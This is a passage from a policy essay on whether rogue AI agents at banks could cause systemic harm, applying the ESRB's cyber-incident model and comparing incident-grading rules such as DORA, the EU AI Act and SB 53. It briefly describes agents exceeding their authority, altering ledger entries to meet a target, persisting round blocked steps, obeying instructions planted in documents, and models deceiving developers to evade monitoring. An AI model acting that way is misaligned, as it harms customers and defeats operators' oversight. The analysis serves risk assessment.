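The argument from responsibility is that if a company leaves a key exposed and an agent uses it, the useful questions afterwards are who left it there and who should have checked. Describing the event as a threat to civilisation makes those questions look petty, and may also suit the company. Scientific American reports that OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident "unprecedented", and a company that suffers something unprecedented sounds less negligent than one that failed to secure its test environment.

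Official advice tries to keep responsibility with the operator. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define legal accountability for agents in their policies. The Financial Stability Board says in a draft that firms and individuals remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises clients to prepare for rising compliance expectations and to build records they can defend. This pressure on operators works only if a court or supervisor can identify whose records to ask for.

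However, saying that the operator should fix the problem doesn't always identify one organisation. In the July incident, OpenAI ran the agents and Hugging Face ran the systems they entered. Both companies had weaknesses, and Hugging Face suffered an intrusion by agents it had never agreed to host. The company best placed to prevent the harm may not be the one that suffers it.

No one is excused because the harm is widespread, so the argument is only a reason to avoid using the word "societal" carelessly. The word is still appropriate when the harm has spread.

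Proponents can also argue that alarm itself does damage. If an official announces that a rogue agent threatens the financial system, depositors may withdraw money from banks that had no fault. This is plausible, but no agent incident has yet tested it. The argument also mainly concerns what to say in public. A supervisor could treat an incident as serious on the first morning and call the other banks, but hold off on a public statement until the facts are clearer. Staying quiet has risks too, because customers who later learn that a bank played down an incident have good reason to distrust the next reassurance.

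### Losses that fall on strangers

The main reply to the operator view is the public good problem. An operator doesn't pay for the losses of strangers, so it spends too little on protection. This can affect even routine settings such as the approval limit.

Suppose a human review costs *c* and catches every bad payment, and a payment of value *V* has a probability *p* of being bad. The company gains from a review if *pV* is greater than *c*, so it reviews only payments above *c*/*p*. With a $2 review and one bad payment in 10,000, that limit is $20,000. Suppose also that each dollar the company loses costs other people another dollar, because suppliers go unpaid and miss payments of their own. Counting those losses, the limit should be *c*/(2*p*), or $10,000. The company isn't being careless when it leaves payments between $10,000 and $20,000 unreviewed, since reviewing them would cost it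 more than it would save, but the reviews would be worth the money for everyone together.

Defenders of the operator view can reasonably answer that a company required to compensate everyone it harmed would lower the limit to $10,000 without a regulator choosing the figure. Such liability works best when the victims are easy to identify and the company can afford to compensate them, but it works badly when the loss exceeds the company's assets or the harm is spread so thinly that nobody sues.

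A supervisor could instead impose the limit directly, but the industry would rather avoid this. In its response to the June draft, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a trade body, broadly agreed with the risks described but asked the Board to keep its approach principles-based and proportionate, and not to let the practices or case studies become prescriptive. Flexibility is reasonable because one dollar limit would hardly suit both a village savings bank and a global clearing bank. But a firm free to choose its own limit will tend to base it on its own losses, so the original problem would remain.

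Faults shared by many firms are harder to treat as a security problem for the individual operator. The Financial Stability Board draft warns that firms relying on the same models or data could behave alike and worsen market stress, and that a supplier may change the model behind a product without adequate notice. A bank can follow every recommendation and still develop the same fault on the same day as its competitors.

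The operator's controls still help. If forty banks share a faulty model and each caps its agent's unreviewed payments at $2 million a day, the agents can send at most $80 million a day without review. That is a lot of money, but the limit holds whatever the fault is. The caps don't protect availability in the same way. When the fault appears, each bank sensibly stops its agent, and all forty then need human reviewers on the same morning. They may also call the same supplier for help, so a plan that would work for one bank alone might fail when the others are using theirs.

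Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has asked firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several companies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's wire report *Fsb*. An operator can do part of this by keeping spare staff or a second supplier, but it can't find out alone how many competitors depend on the same model. The central inventory that Skadden recommends would cover only one firm. Supervisors would have to collect these inventories from every critical operator and compare them to see where the dependence is heaviest before a fault reveals it, though the operators would still do the repairs.

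## The view that an incident becomes systemic only past a threshold

Financial authorities need to know when trouble at one company starts to affect everybody, because central banks then have to step in. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, has given the fullest answer. In 2017 it set up a group to study cyber incidents. *Systemic cyber risk* (ESRB, 2020) presented the group's findings in February 2020, and *The making of a cyber crash* (Ros, 2020) explained the underlying model in detail three months later.

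On this view, the financial system absorbs nearly all cyber incidents, including expensive ones. An incident becomes systemic only when the system can no longer absorb the shock and keep providing the functions the wider economy needs, such as payments. Both documents predate banks' use of agents built on language models, so applying them to a rogue agent takes some interpretation.

### Four phases

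The model divides an incident into context, shock, amplification and systemic event.

The context is whatever made the incident possible. Ros describes the risk at this stage with the expression

cyber risk = (threat × vulnerability × asset × consequence) ÷ countermeasures

but warns that the symbols only show how the parts relate to one another. The context also includes the starting point, which may be one firm, several firms at once, or a supplier. In 2018 the ESRB asked 14 national authorities about weaknesses common among their firms, and all 14 reported poor oversight of suppliers. It found no evidence, however, that any one weakness is more likely than another to cause a systemic event.

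The shock is the initial damage where the incident starts. Ros separates technical damage, such as a corrupted payment file, from the business damage that follows, such as lost revenue or a lawsuit.

Amplification covers what makes the damage grow as it spreads. Some amplifiers are features of the financial system. A firm at the centre of the payment network spreads more damage than one at the edge, and firms that run the same software can fail together. The time of day matters too. The Bank of England expects direct members of CHAPS, Britain's high-value payment system, to settle half of their payments by value by noon and 90% by 5 p.m., so that a failure late in the day delays less money. Slow detection is another amplifier, and Ros cites a 2018 study in which financial firms took 163 days on average to identify a data breach.

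Other amplifiers are more typical of cyber incidents: speed, reach across borders, the persistence of a determined attacker, and the chance of several attacks at once. One amplifier is rarely enough to make an incident systemic. Ros uses the psychologist James Reason's image of defences as slices of Swiss cheese, in which trouble gets through only when the holes line up.

The last phase, the systemic event, begins when the total impact passes what the system can tolerate.

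### How trouble spreads

Ros describes three contagion channels. In the operational channel, one service fails because a service it depends on has failed. In the financial channel, losses or a shortage of cash at one firm cause losses or shortages at others. In the confidence channel, people or institutions stop trusting one another. Contagion in any channel can trigger more in the same channel or in either of the others, which makes nine possible routes.

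In the ESRB's hypothetical case of Bank X, a routine software update corrupts a large bank's overnight payment file. Staff try to reload the payments by hand but miss the deadline for the next day's balances. Cards, cash machines and online banking need those balances, so they stop working. Small businesses can't make or collect payments, and they lose revenue. Customers who can't see their savings start to worry about them.

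The damage then spreads to firms whose computers worked perfectly. Bank X's share price falls, and foreign lenders, who don't know the country well enough to tell its banks apart, charge all of them more. False reports on social media blame a sophisticated attack. Customers of other banks get nervous and withdraw their deposits, leaving those banks short of cash. The software supplier discovers only later that the update had accidentally reused redundant code.

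A loss of confidence can also disrupt operations. In another hypothetical case, attackers tamper with commodity prices and with the records of a clearing house, a firm that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades. Traders who doubt the figures refuse to trade or start making deals outside the normal system. Prices fall, triggering automatic sales that push them down further. The ESRB thought that even this would probably paralyse the markets for several days without endangering financial stability, unless the losses became extreme.

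How quickly trouble moves through the operational channel depends on two properties, tight coupling and complexity, which Ros takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. A tightly coupled system has little slack between its parts, so a failure in one soon reaches the next. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody planned. When a system has both properties, a failure spreads before staff have time to work out what has happened. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in August 2012 without being attacked, because it installed some code incorrectly and made over four million unwanted trades in 45 minutes.

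AI agents probably worsen both properties, because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to understand and one that acts immediately removes slack. Delaying large payments would restore some slack, but customers would face the delay every day and benefit from it only when something went wrong.

### Two thresholds and the gap between them

Ros draws two horizontal lines on a graph of total impact over time. The lower line, the requirements threshold, marks the level of disruption within which authorities expect firms to operate. The upper line is the impact tolerance threshold, beyond which the loss of key functions could seriously harm the economy. The gap between the lines is the system's absorptive capacity. If an incident's impact ends up in the gap, at least one firm has failed to meet its requirements, but the system has coped.

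Authorities can widen the gap by moving the lower line down, but every firm then has to pay to meet stricter requirements. They also can't find the total impact by adding up each firm's losses, because firms react to one another. If one bank stops lending as a precaution, its own loss may be small but the effect on others may be large.

Ros expects impact to grow roughly exponentially, so an incident can move quickly from the lower threshold to the upper one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lower threshold is an impact of 40 and the upper one is 100. If the impact grows by 20% an hour, authorities have about five hours between the two. At 60% an hour, they have slightly less than two, so an official who spends two hours finding out whom to call has no time left to act. This is why the ESRB puts so much emphasis on plans that authorities have agreed and practised beforehand.

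It is hard to decide where the upper threshold should be. In January 2022 the ESRB said that authorities still needed to define an acceptable level of disruption. It then developed "systemic impact tolerance objectives", which are meant to mark the point beyond which the system can no longer tolerate disruption, and was still piloting them in April 2024. In the presentation *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Mazzaferro (2024), the head of the ESRB's secretariat, suggests using these objectives to build an "intervention ladder" that matches official responses to the level of disruption.

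"Systemic only past a threshold" sounds more precise than it currently is, because the model relies mostly on qualitative judgement. Whoever works through a scenario decides at the end whether the impact passed the threshold, so two competent supervisors could follow the same steps and disagree about the same incident. The model is still useful for organising the disagreement, since they would have to say which amplifier or channel they judged differently.

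### NotPetya

The closest thing to a precedent is NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

In the ESRB's phases, the context was a deliberate act that began in the supply chain, through a program with about 400,000 Ukrainian users. The shock was the permanent loss of data at banks, ministries and companies. One large bank lost its network in 45 seconds. Speed and shared networks then amplified the damage, as multinational companies with offices in Ukraine spread it abroad. The shipping company Maersk, which had about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, had to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Ros puts the worldwide damage at over $10 billion. *Cyber Risk Scenarios, the Financial System, and Systemic Risk Assessment* (Kaffenberger and Kopp, 2019) gives a range of $2 billion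 to $10 billion.

Whether NotPetya reached the fourth phase depends on the system in question. The ESRB saw no impact on major financial institutions or markets globally, so NotPetya did not reach that phase for the world's financial system. But within Ukraine, it hit more than 22 banks, six power companies, two airports and four hospitals in Kyiv alone, and wiped a tenth of the country's computers. Ros thinks it might be reasonable to call that a systemic event for the Ukrainian economy.

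Luck also played a part. Maersk apparently recovered its data because one server happened to be offline. The ESRB thinks that if the company had permanently lost all its data, the global economy might have suffered systemic effects.

### What the ESRB concluded

The ESRB's most important finding is that operational disruption alone is unlikely to endanger financial stability while institutions trust one another. If a payment fails, a bank that trusts the sender can wait a day for the money or lend the missing amount. The situation changes when banks become unwilling, rather than just unable, to lend to each other, because repairing the computers may then not restart the lending.

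This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than the ESRB's confident wording suggests. Mazzaferro said in October 2024 that no truly systemic cyber incident had yet occurred, so the ESRB had to rely partly on invented crises. Trust breaks down at the turning point in all three, which mostly shows how the group expected a crisis to develop. Ordinary financial crises are better evidence, because fear has often spread well beyond the banks with the original losses.

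The finding also concerns financial stability, which is narrower than harm to society. Most of the damage that Ros describes in Ukraine was operational. A hospital that can't open its records has a problem even if banks still trust one another. A later ESRB report (2024) said that a serious ransomware attack on a key hub, such as a payment or clearing system, would probably have systemic effects because recovery takes time. So trust may survive a short outage of almost any system, but a long outage at a key hub will strain it.

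The ESRB considers a lasting loss of data integrity the most dangerous kind of shock, especially if the data record who owns what. It illustrates the worst case with a fictional Bank Y. Attackers remain undetected for months, sabotage the bank's recovery procedures, and then wipe account balances, which the bank cannot restore. Customers want to move their money elsewhere, but nobody can confirm how much they have. A temporary loss can cause the same reaction if people believe it is permanent.

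Theft, by contrast, looks too small to become systemic. In 2018, criminals took $13.5 million from Cosmos Bank in India, most of it from cash machines in 28 countries within two hours, but no damage spread beyond the bank. The 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank also caused no wider crisis. Kaffenberger and Kopp describe a possible exception, in which successful thefts become so common that customers lose confidence in the whole sector. The criminals would then unintentionally destroy the sector they steal from.

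Finally, Ros reports that accidents cause less alarm because people find out sooner what went wrong. Real accidents mostly fit this. When Visa's hardware failed in June 2018, a partial outage of about eight hours affected 5.2 million card transactions in Europe, and no financial crisis followed. Accidents also seem to be common. Fallah (2026) writes on the blog of the compliance company Global Relay that system failures made up 51% of the incidents in the European supervisors' first annual count under the EU's digital resilience law. But Bank X was an accident too, and it became a crisis because nobody could explain it in time. The time it takes to explain an incident seems to be what matters, and accidents can usually be explained quickly.

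### A leak, a halt and an altered ledger

The following example uses invented numbers. A bank has 5 million accounts and makes 2 million postings a day, where a posting is an entry that changes an account's balance. The bank gives an AI agent access to customer records, the payment system and the ledger, and the agent exceeds its authority in one of three ways.

In the first case, the agent leaks the records of all 5 million customers.

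- **Context:** the agent could read far more than its job required.
- **Shock:** the bank loses confidentiality, but every balance is correct and payments work. It faces fines, lawsuits and angry customers.
- **Amplification:** a clumsy response could make things worse. After its 2017 breach, the credit agency Equifax took six weeks to tell the public, and its staff then sent some customers to the wrong web address.
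- **Systemic event:** almost certainly not. Ros considers it unlikely that a loss of confidentiality alone would cause one. Customers could suffer fraud for years, but other banks can carry on as normal.

In the second case, the agent halts payments for six hours.

- **Context:** the agent had the power to stop the payment system, perhaps as a safety measure, and used it when it shouldn't have.
- **Shock:** the bank loses availability. If postings arrive evenly over 24 hours, 500,000 of them have to wait.
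- **Amplification:** this depends heavily on the clock. A halt that ends at 6 a.m. may go unnoticed. If the bank belongs to CHAPS and the halt starts at noon, up to half of that day's payments by value could be late, and the firms expecting the money may delay payments of their own.
- **Systemic event:** unlikely. Six hours is well beyond the two-hour recovery target that regulators set for payment and clearing systems, so a comparable requirement for this bank would put the incident above the lower threshold. But everyone can see when the service returns, and the money is still there.

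In the third case, the agent wrongly alters 0.1% of postings, and nobody notices for ten days. That makes 2,000,000 × 0.001 × 10 = 20,000 wrong entries. If each affects a different account, 0.4% of customers have a wrong balance.

The context could be as ordinary as permission to correct small discrepancies. Unusually, nobody experiences a shock for ten days. Then the bank discovers that some of its last 20 million postings are wrong, without knowing which. Each customer has a 1 in 250 chance of being affected. The bank can't yet confirm any customer's balance, so all 5 million have a reason to doubt theirs, although at least 4,980,000 of the balances are correct.

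Restarting the system would not correct the wrong entries. Restoring a copy from before the trouble would remove the 20,000 wrong entries along with 19.98 million correct ones, which the bank would have to enter again from the original payment instructions. Suppose the bank instead ran an automated check that flagged 99% of the wrong entries and 1% of the correct ones. It would flag 219,600 entries, of which only 19,800 were wrong. At five minutes each, 200 people working eight-hour days would need more than eleven days to review them, and the 200 errors the check missed would remain.

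During those days, the incident is in its amplification phase. Wrong balances lead to refused payments and unpaid bills. Other banks hesitate to rely on this bank's figures. Customers hear that the bank is still checking and wonder why it is taking so long. If enough of them try to withdraw their money, the operational problem turns into a financial one, a bank run.

Even so, the altered ledger doesn't automatically become systemic. The other bank in each outside payment has its own record, which helps to find the errors. The bank may also keep protected copies of essential data apart from its normal systems, a practice called data vaulting that the ESRB recommends exploring. With good copies, it might correct the ledger over a weekend. If somebody had noticed on the first day, the bank would have had 2,000 wrong entries among 2 million postings, a tenth of the work. The same error rate could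 therefore cause a brief embarrassment for the bank or a national problem, depending mostly on when the bank notices and how quickly it can prove which balances are right.

### An agent without a clear motive

Ros sorts threats by source (human, technological or natural), by motive (deliberate or accidental), and by whether they start inside or outside the firm. A rogue agent is hard to classify by any of these criteria. Ros defines technological threats as physical or chemical processes acting on materials, which hardly describes an agent that edits a ledger. If an outsider has manipulated the agent, the threat comes from both inside and outside.

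Motive is the hardest part to establish. The agent might have altered the 20,000 entries by accident because it misread a date format. It might have changed entries until they matched to meet a target for reducing discrepancies, in which case the changes were intentional but nobody meant harm. Or an outsider might have deliberately planted instructions in a document that the agent read. In all three cases, the logs could show the same authorised agent making the same changes, and the bank couldn't rely on the agent's own explanation.

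The bank can cut off the agent within minutes, but it may need weeks to find out why it misbehaved. Until then, it can't tell customers whether an attacker still has a way in, or tell other banks that use the same model whether their own agents will do the same thing. A rogue agent incident may therefore lack the main advantage that accidents have in the ESRB's analysis, which is a quick explanation.

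Classifying agents by motive could also mislead supervisors about the other amplifiers. Ros ties persistence to a human adversary's determination, but an agent that keeps looking for a way round a blocked step is persistent without any malice. Ros also says simultaneous incidents typically result only from deliberate acts, but forty banks with the same faulty model could have simultaneous incidents that nobody coordinated. Finally, Ros expects deliberate damage to integrity to start with some other loss, such as when an intruder tricks an employee and gets in under a false identity. The bank's own agent can skip that stage because it already has permission to write to the ledger.

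However, most rogue agents would probably be less dangerous to Bank Y than the deliberate attackers, who sabotaged the backups, chose a sensitive date and could have spread rumours afterwards. An agent that misreads dates, for example, has no reason to do any of this. It is likely to leave the backups alone unless its access or its goal happens to include them.

The model still works despite this problem because Ros allows analysts to ignore the cause and start from the impact. A supervisor can ask which records are unreliable and when the bank will be able to vouch for them, whatever the agent was trying to do. But the supervisor soon needs to know the cause as well, because stopping one agent is enough if the fault lies in one bank's settings, whereas a fault in the shared AI model means calling every other bank that uses it.

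### Electricity and defence

Ros says the model can be used for operational disruption from any source, but he built it for finance. Kaffenberger and Kopp quote a broader definition from the World Economic Forum, which covers incidents that cascade through any critical infrastructure and harm public safety, the economy or national security. So the idea extends beyond banks, but each of the ESRB's findings needs to be checked separately to see whether it does too.

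The phases and the operational channel also apply well to electricity. A power grid is complex and tightly coupled, faults can spread through it, and spare capacity serves as the buffer. The upper threshold is probably easier to define than in finance, because one can count the homes without power and the hours they have been without it. Confidence doesn't have the special role it has in finance, where a bank can collapse because people believe it will. A blackout can be systemic even if the public still trusts the power company. It may then damage finance too, because banks need electricity, and Kaffenberger and Kopp include that case among their scenarios.

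The model fits defence less well. Integrity and uncertainty matter at least as much as in a bank, because an officer who doubts a warning may have to act before anyone can check it. But Ros describes an impact that accumulates across many firms until it crosses a threshold. In a military network, one false report could lead to one irreversible decision, and the worst harm would then come almost at the start, leaving authorities no gradual build-up to interrupt. The buffer would be whatever time and independent information the decision-maker has. Military and civilian systems also depend on each other. In one of Kaffenberger and Kopp's scenarios, a country attacks its rival's government cloud services, telecommunications and energy distribution to delay a military response, causing weeks of outages in the rival's payments and trading.

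A threshold can also lead people to overlook serious harm that doesn't spread. If a rogue agent caused deaths at only one hospital, the incident wouldn't be systemic in the ESRB's sense, but the public would still be entitled to care about it. The threshold is more useful for deciding when a central bank or a government has to act than for deciding whether an incident matters.

### Where the three views part

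Mastrogiacomo, the cyber agencies and the ESRB could agree on every fact about the altered ledger and still describe it differently. Part of the dispute is only about words. The rest comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer:

1. **Do agents exceed their authority?** Mastrogiacomo's warning about companies' own agents depends on this happening regularly and without an outside attacker. If nearly every case turns out to involve a stolen key or a careless setting, the operator view becomes stronger. The ESRB's model has little to say here, because it starts once something has gone wrong.
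2. **Does the harm leave the operator?** A shared model or a central position in the network would carry it outwards. Defenders of the operator view expect limits on permissions and spare staff to contain most cases. Mastrogiacomo assumes that harm spreads from any important enough organisation, and the ESRB expects it to do so only when several amplifiers coincide.
3. **Can people undo it in time?** The time available differs enormously. A bank may have days to correct a ledger, while an officer may have minutes to question a warning. Operators' fallback plans deserve confidence only if they work within the time that the particular service allows.
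4. **Does trust break?** The ESRB's view of banks depends on this more than on anything else. Mastrogiacomo treats the loss of trust as nearly automatic, which the long history of card fraud makes doubtful. Counting how many people actually moved their money or changed their habits after a real failure would be better evidence than another invented bank.

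## How governments grade cyber incidents

The ESRB's upper threshold still has no agreed number. Other authorities have had to settle on usable criteria, because banks need to know when they must call their supervisor and officials need to know when to alert a minister. Their scales measure different things, so the same event can be a national matter on one scale and not count at all on another.

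### Harm to a country

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016), usually called PPD-41, sets out how the US government responds to cyber incidents. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties, or health and safety of the American people. A group of related incidents can also qualify. The definition sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't require malice. The directive's opening paragraph lists malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity. Because PPD-41 is a directive and not a statute, a president can replace it without Congress's approval.

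SecurityWeek's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41 Describes a National Cyber Incident Response Plan* describes a companion scale that grades severity in six colour-coded levels, starting at zero (white) for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. Significant incidents begin at level three. In Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy*, Nathaniel Gleicher, a former White House cyber security official, said the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails would probably rate a three. That breach interrupted no public service, so the rating presumably rests on harm to public confidence or foreign relations. The directive gives officials no way to measure public confidence, so they have to predict it.

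Agencies may form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to respond to a significant incident. Two agencies can ask for one, and the government must form one if the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. The FBI leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim recover, and the Director of National Intelligence's office handles intelligence. The government generally leaves it to the victim to tell the public, and if it makes its own statement, it tries to agree on the wording with the victim.

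Britain's official scale also has six categories and few numerical thresholds. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reserves category 1 for an attack that causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. Ministers then take charge through COBR, the government's emergency committee. Category 2 covers an attack with a serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. According to the Scottish Government's *Public sector cyber incident co-ordination procedure*, the NCSC and law enforcement, rather than the victim, determine the category.

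### A major incident at a financial firm

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, has by far the most exact thresholds. They appear in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which is still in force. The firm first checks whether the incident affected a critical service. If it did, the incident is "major" when it passes at least two of these six thresholds:

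- **Clients and transactions:** more than 10% of the clients using the service, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial firms it deals with through that service, or more than 10% of a normal day's transactions by number or value. Harm to a client that matters especially to the business or the market also counts.
- **Reputation:** media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that would damage the business.
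- **Time:** an incident longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a service that supports a critical function.
- **Geography:** an impact in two or more member states.
- **Data:** a loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000.

An incident is major if somebody gains malicious, unauthorised access to a critical system and could cause data losses, whether or not it meets any other threshold.

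The bar for a major incident is low. If a bank's app is down for two and a half hours and a newspaper mentions it, the bank has probably passed two thresholds. Once the bank classifies the incident as major, it must notify its national authority within four hours, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. A fuller report is due within 72 hours of that notification, and a final one within another month. The national authority forwards the details to the European Central Bank and the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, so that they can alert other countries.

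The ESAs' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents in the first year. The number of separate events was lower, because each affected firm reports for itself, and one failure at a supplier shared by many small banks can generate dozens of reports. The count also leaves out about 15% of the year's notified incidents, whose final reports had not arrived by the cut-off date. Almost 60% of the incidents counted affected fewer than 1,000 clients, or none, and less than 18% affected another financial firm. Only 10% were cyber security incidents.

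The ESAs think these figures suggest that firms mostly contain incidents. That seems right for the effects on clients and other firms. The cost figures are less reliable, because almost 40% of reports included no costs and the ESAs suspect that some firms left out staff time they should have counted. "Major" here also means major for the firm. Around 16% of the incidents qualified as major partly because of reputational damage, which is the DORA criterion closest to public confidence, and the firm itself judges whether it has suffered that damage.

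### Two laws about AI

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 start from the AI system instead of the service it disrupts. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
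- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act takes effect in stages, so its definition of a serious incident applied before the duty to report one.

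Read literally, the word "irreversible" could exclude many incidents, such as a blackout that ends the next morning with no lasting damage, although a death during the blackout would count. The list of high-risk systems is also narrow. It includes safety components in electricity supply and systems that score people's creditworthiness, but probably not an agent that pays a firm's invoices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, which could cover some of what the list leaves out.

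SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading its developer's or user's control.

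Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which can be smaller than a catastrophe. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or even one bodily injury. So does harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, or tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident counts if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

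### Counting the money

The Cyber Monitoring Centre in London is an independent company, so its grades have no legal force, but insurers can use them much as they use hurricane categories. According to SC Magazine UK's *Cyber Events Now Assessed on Severity*, the Centre considers events that could cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data to assess. It publishes a category from one to five, with a report explaining the choice.

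A committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, makes the decision within 30 days. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, on the hack of the carmaker JLR, says that the committee weighs the cost to the UK economy against the number of citizens affected. The Law Society of Ireland's *Cyber-incident Richter scale ‘a first’* quotes the Centre as using the share of British organisations affected, not the number of citizens. The quotation is probably more reliable. The difference would matter for an event that hit one bank with ten million customers, because it would affect many citizens but few organisations.

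Computer Weekly reports that when the Centre tried out its method in 2024 on three events, some of the most talked-about attacks had not done the most damage to the UK economy. It gives the example of the May 2023 attack on the file transfer service MOVEit, which exposed the personal data of around 64 million people.

### One faulty update on six scales

On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments, even though there had been no attack.

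Only the American and NCSC scales were in regular use that day, so the other grades below apply today's rules to an earlier event.

| Scale | What it counts | Who decides | What follows | CrowdStrike update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US severity schema | Likely harm to security, the economy, health or public confidence | Federal agencies | Coordination across agencies; victim usually informs the public | Significant, so at least level three |
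| UK NCSC categories | Attacks that harm essential services, security, the economy or life | NCSC and law enforcement | Ministers take charge in category 1 | No grade in the top two categories |
| DORA | Clients, transactions, hours, countries, data, money, reputation | The financial firm | First report within 24 hours, two more later | Major at some banks, not at others |
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm, irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breaches of rights | The AI system's provider | Report within two to 15 days | Outside the scale |
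| Cyber Monitoring Centre | Money and the share of organisations affected | A committee of experts | Public category and event report | Above the £100 million entry line |
| California SB 53 | Deaths, injuries, over $1 billion of property loss, deception of the developer | The model's developer | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Outside the scale |

The American grade follows from the definition, because the update stopped computers from working and the economic harm was clear within hours. It is nearly as certain that the incident would qualify for a grade from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, since British losses almost surely exceeded £100 million. The Centre's entry conditions don't mention malice, but Computer Weekly describes its subject as systemic cyber attacks, so the committee might have had to decide first whether malice is required.

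DORA would have graded the event separately for each financial firm. A bank whose payment service was down for three hours for a fifth of its clients would have had to report a major incident, while a bank that used other security software would have had nothing to report. CrowdStrike would not have had to report under DORA because it isn't a financial firm. The two AI laws would not have applied because no high-risk AI system or frontier model caused the crash.

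The NCSC scale gives this event no category, which is the strangest result, since an attack with the same consequences could easily have reached category 2. The NCSC has a reason to define its top categories by attacks. After an attack, the attacker may still be inside the network, and police and intelligence officers have work to do, whereas an accident mainly needs engineers, though ministers can meet about an accident too. But this definition makes the scale partly a measure of how bad an event is and partly a measure of who should respond to it.

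Even the ESRB has not been consistent about whether accidents count as cyber incidents. The ESRB's *Mitigating systemic cyber risk* (2022) adopted a definition of a cyber incident that applies "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". In October 2024, a presentation by the head of its secretariat listed the CrowdStrike update among past near misses but described it as "not cyber, but warning signal".

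A scale that requires malice is especially hard to apply to a rogue agent, because the operator may need weeks to learn whether an outsider manipulated it. The Obama administration warned in a fact sheet on PPD-41 that important information, including the nature of the perpetrator, may be unknown at the start of an incident. The NCSC could treat an unexplained agent incident as an attack until somebody shows otherwise, and careful officials probably would. If the scale were based on harm, they wouldn't have to guess whether the incident was an attack before grading it.

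### From a major incident to a systemic one

None of these scales marks the point at which a cyber incident endangers Europe's financial system as a whole. In a January 2022 report, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) proposed a pan-European systemic cyber incident coordination framework to prepare for such an incident.

The danger it had in mind was a coordination failure, in which one authority's response contradicts or undermines another's. Suppose a faulty agent has corrupted records at banks in three countries. A cyber agency might tell the banks to disconnect from their shared supplier while a central bank needs them connected to finish the day's payments. One country's supervisor might announce that deposits are safe on the same morning that a neighbouring country's supervisor closes a bank's branches. Each decision could be reasonable locally, but customers who heard about both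 supervisors' actions would have a new reason to worry, and the response would have made the shock bigger.

The ESRB found that existing plans for cyber crises covered technical repair and those for financial crises covered financial stability, but no EU-level plan linked the two. It proposed a framework for sharing information among financial authorities, coordinating their actions and communicating with the public. The framework included an agreed vocabulary, contact lists, secure channels with a backup, and statements drafted in advance. Any financial authority could activate it. The ESRB also wanted additional triggers, above DORA's thresholds, for recognising when a major incident was becoming systemic.

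The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) took on building the framework. EIOPA's *ESAs establish framework to strengthen coordination in case of systemic cyber incidents* (2024) announced a secretariat and a forum on 17 July 2024, two days before the CrowdStrike update. Participants include national supervisors, the European Central Bank, the EU's cyber security agency and the European Commission, according to Mondaq. The ESAs published terms of reference on 27 January 2025, Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports.

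A month later, on 27 February, a storage fault made T2, the euro area's main system for large payments, unavailable for about ten hours. The system that settles securities trades was down for about eight. Some salaries and pensions arrived late. The operators switched to a second site and checked the integrity of the data before restarting. Yet the ESRB's *Summary Compliance report* (2026) says that, as of December 2025, nobody had invoked the framework in a real incident.

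That decision may have been right. Staff found the cause, the money was still there and banks kept trusting one another, so by the ESRB's own theory there should have been no crisis. The decision also means that no one knows how well the framework works.

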